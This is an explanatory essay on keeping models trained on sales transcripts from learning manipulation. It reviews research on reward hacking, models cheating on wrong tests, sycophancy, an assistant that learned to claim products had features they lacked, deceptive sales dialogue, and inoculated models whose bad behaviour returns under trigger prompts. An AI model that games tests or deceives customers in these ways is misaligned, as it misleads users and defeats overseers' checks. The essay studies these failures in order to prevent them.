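The most careful comparison of outcome-based and process-based training used primary-school arithmetic. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to solve word problems step by step. In the outcome-based version, the model went through several rounds of writing 96 solutions to each problem and training on those that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it trained on complete solutions written by people.

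They then counted wrong answers and had people check the solutions with correct answers for mistakes in the steps, which checking the answer alone can't catch.

| What the model learned from | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions that reached the right answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own correct solutions, with a reward model picking the best attempt | 16.6% | 12.4% |
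| People's solutions, with a reward model picking the best attempt | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two methods were about equally good at getting the answer, but the outcome-based model more often used faulty reasoning to get there. In one solution, a man changes his face mask six times a day, and the model multiplies by two because "there are 2 days in a day". The error rates for reasoning are rough. The 19.8 per cent figure falls to 7.9 if both raters had to find a mistake and rises to 31.7 if only one did.

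One result is encouraging for training on outcomes. Uesato and colleagues trained the reward models in the table to predict only whether the final answer would be right, but the models apparently learned to recognise good steps as well. Their ratings of individual steps agreed with the human checkers 85 per cent of the time, and with the labels they had been trained on only 77 per cent. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same idea, rewarding a judge only for predicting the outcome correctly to improve how it checks the steps.

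A wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, so a judge trained to predict whether the answer is right learns to notice mistakes. Uesato and colleagues warn against expecting this in other domains. Manipulation may raise reported user satisfaction, and a judge trained to predict sales would learn to recognise a false deadline as a sign that a sale is likely.

The same difference appears in later work on step-by-step feedback. Lightman and colleagues released a large set of human step labels with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), showed that such feedback can improve reasoning. But human labels are expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a substitute that estimates the value of each step from the final result, without anyone judging the step itself. Applied to sales,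 this method would again favor replies by their outcome. The invented deadline would score highest, because it led to a sale more often than any other reply to the customer who wanted to think about it.

Models that score steps also make mistakes that other models can exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) describes these scoring models as vulnerable to bias, poor calibration and reward hacking, and *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward fluent but wrong reasoning. In mathematics, the remedy is to tie the step scores to the final answer, which a computer can check. The broadband firm can't do the same, because its final outcome is the sale, which it has reason to distrust as a signal.

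The firm could instead choose calls by conduct alone, ignoring whether they sold. Uesato and colleagues consider this kind of feedback, in which people evaluate each action by itself. An action then earns nothing extra for changing what users want later. On the sales floor, unnoticed pressure would no longer make a call more likely to be chosen, and the share of calls using it would stay at 1 per cent however often the firm repeated the selection. But this holds only if the judge is indifferent to the pressure. If smooth pressure sounds like good selling to the judge, calls that use it will again be more likely to be chosen.

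### Habits that survive in clean examples

Filtering might not solve the problem even if the judge caught every manipulative example. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by cheating, with code written to fit that one case. When instructed to pass the tests at any cost, it cheated 28 per cent of the time.

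The researchers threw out every solution that cheated and checked the remaining examples partly by hand. They trained the model on the honest solutions but left out the instruction to pass by any means. The trained model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same type. When they kept the instruction, the same training reduced cheating.

The solutions were honest, but half of the reasoning written before them mentioned the tests, and in about a third the model stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the model considered building a workaround for the incorrect test before deciding to write correct code first. Azarbal and colleagues think training reinforced this preoccupation with the tests along with the honest solutions.

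The finding comes from only one kind of programming task and a small set of examples, and the researchers didn't train a model on the solutions without the reasoning. GPT-4.1, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less after training on the same examples. But every model they tested cheated more when trained without the instruction than with it.

A sales transcript includes what the seller says to set up a lie, though not the seller's private reasoning. If sellers usually ask "are you in a hurry today?" before inventing a deadline, a firm that cuts only the deadline still trains its model to ask the question. Dropping whole calls that contain a lie would remove most of these setups, but not those from calls where the customer bought before the seller lied. The transcript may also omit an instruction that shaped the call. If a manager has told sellers to make a sale on every call, they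 will talk accordingly, and the model will learn to talk that way without being told to.

A later paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reverses this method. The model writes replies under instructions that discourage bad behaviour, then trains on them as if the instructions had permitted it. This kept models from learning several kinds of cheating, and from becoming sycophantic, without better labels. The method suits a firm that retrains on its model's own calls, but it can't be applied to calls that human sellers have already made, because they can't make those calls again under better instructions.

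### Looking inside the model for bad examples

Another way to find what a judge misses is to estimate how each example would affect the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method that starts with a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy. The researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and record the difference in its internal activity, which they call a persona vector. Before any training, they can estimate how far each example would push the model along that vector.

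They tested this on a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, using two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training on the examples that scored highest for sycophancy made the models more sycophantic than training on random ones, and training on the lowest-scoring examples typically made them less so. The pattern held even after another language model had removed the examples that were openly sycophantic. Surprisingly, the remaining examples that scored high included requests for romantic role-play.

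For the broadband firm, this would be a second judge that would miss different things from the first. It wouldn't need to be very good, because at a lift of 2, catching a little over half of the unnoticed pressure would stop that pressure from growing. But Anthropic didn't test the method on false urgency, only on sycophancy, invention of facts, "evil" and a few milder traits such as politeness. The conversations were also with chatbots, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on human sellers. And a manager would struggle to justify discarding a profitable call in which a reader can find nothing wrong.

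### What firms know about supervising sellers

Managers had to choose between judging results and judging conduct long before language models existed. Anderson and Oliver (1987), in *Perspectives on behavior-based versus outcome-based salesforce control systems*, set out the distinction that later research uses. *Behavior- and Outcome-Based Sales Control Systems* (2013) explains that under outcome control, the firm treats revenue as sufficient evidence of a good seller. Under behaviour control, the firm monitors how the seller works. A summary on Social Science Space (2015) describes outcome measures as "essentially indifferent" to how sellers get their results, which also fairly describes outcome filtering.

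Supervising conduct may not reduce sales. *Salesforce performance and behaviour-based management processes in business-to-business sales organizations*, a study of UK companies, found that firms that supervised conduct more closely had sellers who behaved better by the study's measures and also achieved better results. However, good management in general may explain both the closer supervision and the better results. Most earlier research on salesforce management systems compared firms at a single point in time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, according to *Do salesforce management systems actually drive salesperson intentions?* A review of the field, *30 years later*, suggests that no single system is best for every firm.

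Good conduct in this research also differs from honesty. A manager may supervise how many customers a seller visits or how well the seller knows the product, and the seller can do well on both while lying about deadlines. The research gives some reason to think a firm can supervise conduct and still prosper, but it can't show how much manipulation such supervision prevents.

### Disputed calls, lost sales and things left unsaid

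A rule is less useful the more people disagree about when someone has broken it. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20 per cent of their human labels on arithmetic problems because the checkers disagreed too much or found the problem ambiguous. Manipulation is harder to judge. Yue and colleagues had 14 trained people score 1,680 conversations, and even those who scored the same conversations used the scale quite differently. After the researchers corrected for this, the human scores had a correlation of 0.459 with an AI judge's scores. The people and the AI judge clearly responded to something in common, but one set of scores explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

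That AI judge could also read the private reasoning in which each model planned its reply, which a sales transcript doesn't include. It was instructed to be suspicious and to count even one extra sentence of empathy as manipulation if the model had planned it. A judge that strict would remove much of the warmth from a firm's training data. The 5 per cent of honest calls that it wrongly dropped would tend to be the warmer ones, so the model might end up noticeably colder than the sellers.

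A good judge also reduces the firm's sales. If customers responded as they did to the sellers, a model that used false deadlines in 18.2 per cent of its calls would make about 1,773 sales in 10,000 calls, and one that used them in 2.3 per cent would make about 1,534. The extra 240 or so sales all come from people who bought because of a lie, so there is a good case for giving them up. But the sales manager will notice the drop, and the easiest way to reverse it is to relax the rules.

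Some deception can't be detected from the transcript alone. "This price ends on Friday" is useful information if it's true, but the judge needs the firm's price list to check it. For other claims, it would need the coverage map or the customer's existing contract. Jones and Bergen accept that the text alone may not show whether a conversation was harmful, and suggest making detectors oversensitive and having people review what they flag.

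Omissions are even harder to detect. Jones and Bergen note that a system that says only true things can mislead by choosing which ones to say. Suppose the seller describes the first year's price accurately but never mentions that it doubles in the second. Nothing in the transcript breaks a rule against lying. The firm can add a rule that a call fails unless the seller states the second year's price, which a judge can easily check. But someone has to think of each such fact beforehand. Otherwise, nobody notices the omission until the customer's bill arrives in the thirteenth month.

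## Would a better measure of success solve it?

A firm could count a sales call as a success only if the customer still wants the contract some time later. By then the customer may know things that the transcript of the sale doesn't show, such as that the bill doubles in the thirteenth month.

### Counting only the sales that last

Suppose the broadband firm waits a month before choosing its training calls and discards every sale that the customer has cancelled by then. Customers cancel 60 per cent of the sales that involved a false deadline and 10 per cent of the others.

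| | Calls | Sales | Sales that last a month | Lasting sales per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False deadline | 1,000 | 300 | 120 | 12 |
| No false deadline | 9,000 | 1,350 | 1,215 | 13.5 |

False deadlines had a lift of 2 for sales but 0.89 for lasting sales. Selecting calls by lasting sales therefore lowers their share from 10 per cent of all calls to 9.0 per cent of the selected ones, whereas selecting by sales raises it to 18.2 per cent. Nobody has to write a rule or read a transcript. Repeating the selection now lowers the share further, to about 3 per cent after ten rounds if the lift stayed the same.

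A small change in the cancellation rate would reverse this result, though. The new lift is the old one multiplied by the share of pressured sales that last and divided by the share of other sales that last, which gives 2 × 0.4/0.9, or about 0.89. If customers cancelled 50 per cent of the pressured sales instead of 60, the lift would be 1.11 and false deadlines would spread again. Both cancellation rates are invented, so a real firm would have to look up its own.

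Suppose that buyers who discover the lie cancel, and that the rest cancel as often as anyone else. The lift then drops below 1 only if the share who find out in time is more than

1 − 1/lift.

That is half of the deceived buyers for a lift of 2, and 74 per cent for a lift of 3.8, like that of the aggressive web page in the data-protection experiment.

Complaints are a much weaker signal because so few people make them. If 2 per cent of deceived buyers complain and 0.5 per cent of other buyers do, a lie makes a complaint four times as likely, but discarding every sale that led to a complaint would only lower the share of sales involving a false deadline from 18.2 to 18.0 per cent. The firm could instead compare average results for each tactic and subtract a penalty for complaints, but each complaint would have to cancel out about 29 sales before honest calls scored higher. The firm would also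 still need a judge to identify which calls used each tactic.

### Lies that customers never discover

A customer finds out that a deadline was false if the same price is still online a week later. A customer who is falsely told that their old router is a fire risk may never find out. If both lies double the chance of a sale, selecting for lasting sales makes the false deadline less common but leaves the router lie with its full lift of 2. If a firm retrained its model every year on the model's own lasting sales, lies that customers don't discover would gradually replace the ones they do.

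Sellers can also make sales last, for instance by never telling customers they have a right to cancel. Some customers don't know they have anything to cancel, like many of the people who signed up for the data protection plan through a double negative.

Waiting longer would catch more of these cases, including the price that doubles in the second year. But a firm that waits thirteen months trains its model on last year's tariffs. It also keeps fewer calls, which raises the limit on how much more common a lie can become. After one month of cancellations it keeps 13.35 per cent of calls instead of 16.5, so a lie that customers never discover could become up to 7.5 times as common, rather than about six.

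Adding more measures may help, depending on what they cover. Meta balanced heart reactions against helpfulness and safety, but its assistant still learned to say goodbye too often.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

A developer might be able to avoid the wait by simulating what happens after the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. They argue that someone who rates advice straight away is partly predicting how it will turn out, and that the assistant can get a better rating by making them too optimistic.

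In each conversation, a customer chose between three products, such as televisions, and had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each product, some of them marked "not specified", but the customer had to ask about them. A large Llama model played the customer, decided what to buy and then picked which of two shops had given better service. In the ordinary version, it made this comparison immediately. In the hindsight version, it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

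Liang and colleagues scored the real value of each simulated customer's choice. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on customers' immediate judgements, satisfaction rose almost to the maximum, but the average value fell to −0.71 because the model had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When they trained it on judgements made with hindsight, satisfaction was lower but the average value was 0.18.

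They then tested two versions of a newer Llama model on 200 people, who asked set questions and read replies prepared in advance.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after choosing (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

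The first row is the worrying one for a firm that selects calls by customer ratings, because people were about equally happy with both assistants until they learned what they had bought.

The hindsight model could still exploit what customers never learned. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant said that only the $950 model had them, although the $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and it had adjustable racks, so hindsight didn't reveal that the claim was false. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the simulated customer the details of every product afterwards. This addresses the problem, but a broadband firm's customers rarely see what they weren't offered.

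Evaluators must also decide how far ahead to look. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight judgements approach the true value of an outcome as the evaluator sees more of the future. How quickly this happens depends on how much later events matter. Suppose that each month of an open-ended contract matters 5 per cent less than the month before. A firm that watches only the first month sees 5 per cent of the total weight, and one that watches for thirteen months sees 49 per cent. This is a worst case, since the problems with most bad contracts probably show up sooner.

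Liang and colleagues used no human sales records, and a language model made every judgement in the training data. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the model always chose the same shop as the majority of 30 people. The broadband firm can learn from real cancellations, so simulation would be most useful to it for consequences that take too long to appear.

### Rewarding the seller for what the buyer believes

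Another way around the undiscovered lie is to check whether the customer believes anything false at the end of the call. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, built a measure of this kind. In their main task, a model playing a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Five facts about the house are either true or false, such as whether it has a garage. Another model estimates which of them the buyer believes at the start and at the end, and the score is

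(false beliefs at the end − false beliefs at the start) ÷ number of seller turns.

The researchers then rescale the measure to run from 0 to 1. Unlike a rule against lying, it can detect omissions and evasions. In one of their examples, a customer asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The agent never says anything plainly false, but the customer ends up with three false beliefs about the laptop. Across 60 conversations, the measure had a correlation of 0.79 with deception ratings from 20 people. All four alternatives had lower correlations, including 0.67 for counting deceptive statements.

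Abdulhai and colleagues used the measure as a reward in reinforcement learning, which scored whole conversations instead of single replies.

| Version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Success at the task | Misleading of the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on the conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned on a filtered set of them | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Rewarded for misleading the buyer less | 0.40 | 0.11 |

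The reward cut deception by 77.6 per cent compared with the ordinary chat version. Success fell by about a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues say the reward didn't significantly sacrifice performance. Filtered fine-tuning halved deception with almost no loss of performance, but they don't describe the filter, which makes the result less encouraging for the broadband firm. Scores also varied widely between conversations. Telling a model to be honest didn't reliably reduce deception, and one larger Llama model misled buyers slightly more with that instruction than without it.

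Language models wrote both sides of every conversation, so this method hasn't been tested on human sales or support records either. A firm could adapt it by ringing new customers the next day and asking what they will pay in the second year, whether the offer had a deadline and how they can cancel. It could then train only on sales whose buyers answered correctly. This would also catch a lie about the router, but only if the firm had thought to ask about it.

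### Labelling good and bad conduct

If no measure of success is good enough, a developer can keep the mixed data and label it for good and bad conduct instead of "sold" and "not sold".

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested this approach by training small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on web pages or computer code. Software scored each sentence for offensiveness or personal information, and each line of code for poor style. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence or line based on its score. When they wanted the model to write something, they began with the "good" marker.

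The average offensiveness of the models' writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. Discarding the bad documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did. Giving better text more weight in training, as some developers do with successful conversations, improved conduct only slightly and reduced ability.

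Marking individual sentences worked much better than marking whole documents. For the broadband firm, this suggests giving the invented deadline in the ninth minute a bad label and the honest explanation before it a good one. But the firm would be adding labels late, to a model that had already been trained to produce language. Korbak and colleagues' model had a leakage score for personal information of 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only from the halfway point. They also note that Google got good results on offensive language with PaLM 2 by labelling only a fraction of the training data.

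The 30 false deadlines that the firm's judge missed would be labelled as good conduct, so if whole calls were labelled, a perfect learner would use false deadlines as often as it would after filtering. The labelled model has also learned the bad conduct, and someone may be able to bring it out. In Korbak and colleagues' tests, the text got steadily worse over ten rounds of hostile prompts, although the labelled models resisted them far better than ordinary ones. The tests didn't cover sales or support conversations.

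### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Labelling requires someone to sort the examples, but inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025, can work without sorting. The developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when using the model. The broadband firm would put "invent a deadline if it helps to close the sale" before every call in its training set. It can use old recordings because the sellers don't have to make the calls again.

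Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a simple case in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that prompt was removed, though still often in capitals. They think the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general.

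In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on sycophancy. They trained a small model on conversations in which the user always proposes the correct answer to a maths problem, and the model praises the user and agrees. Without inoculation, the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong answers. So a developer who inoculates against warmth may end up with a colder model that still misleads people.

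Their other test is the closest any of these methods has come to the human demonstrations in question. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on about 24,000 human replies from ChangeMyView that automatic judges had rated both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five training instructions to be mean or harassing made the model less toxic than adding a safety instruction only at the time of use, and those four also made it slightly more persuasive. The replies are real attempts to change minds, but the researchers selected them by the judges' ratings instead of by deltas, and they measured toxicity, not deception. Neither team used sales or support records.

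Wichers and colleagues also offer a rough formula for how much the model's ordinary behaviour will change:

change = k × (rate in the training data − rate the instruction already produces before training).

Here k is how much of what the model learns in training carries over once the instruction is removed, and in a small test it was usually close to 1. Suppose that 18.2 per cent of the firm's chosen calls contain a false deadline, and that before training its model never invents one unprompted. If the instruction makes the untrained model invent one in 12 per cent of calls, training should raise its rate without the instruction to about 6 per cent. If the instruction makes the untrained model invent one in 18.2 per cent of calls, the rate without it should stay at zero after training. But if the model refuses the instruction because of its safety training, the method has no effect.

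Refusal is an obstacle. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out bad medical advice and similar behaviour, possibly for this reason, although asking the model to play a villain worked better. Inoculation can also stop a model from learning something useful. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated a model against playfulness, it also failed to learn empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic. An instruction to pressure customers might likewise stop a sales model from learning enthusiasm.

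The developer also has to know the bad behaviour beforehand, so the method is little help with tactics that nobody at the firm has noticed. Early tests suggested that the method's effect weakens with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested by Wichers and colleagues more willing to misbehave when asked.

Inoculation prompting may suppress the behaviour without removing it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on bad advice, such as risky financial tips, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 1.2 per cent of the time without any instruction and 48.1 per cent of the time with the training instruction restored.

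Milder prompts, including a request for unusual tips, also brought some of the behaviour back. Even "You write secure code" did so in models that Tan and colleagues had trained on insecure code. A sales manager who told an inoculated model to close a sale on every call might unintentionally trigger the false deadlines, and an audit under the model's usual instructions wouldn't reveal this. Kwon and colleagues predicted which prompts were dangerous from how closely the model's internal activity resembled its activity during training. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the harmful answers, compared with 0.67 for predictions based on the prompts' wording. A firm that tested only prompts worded like its training instruction could therefore miss some of the triggers.
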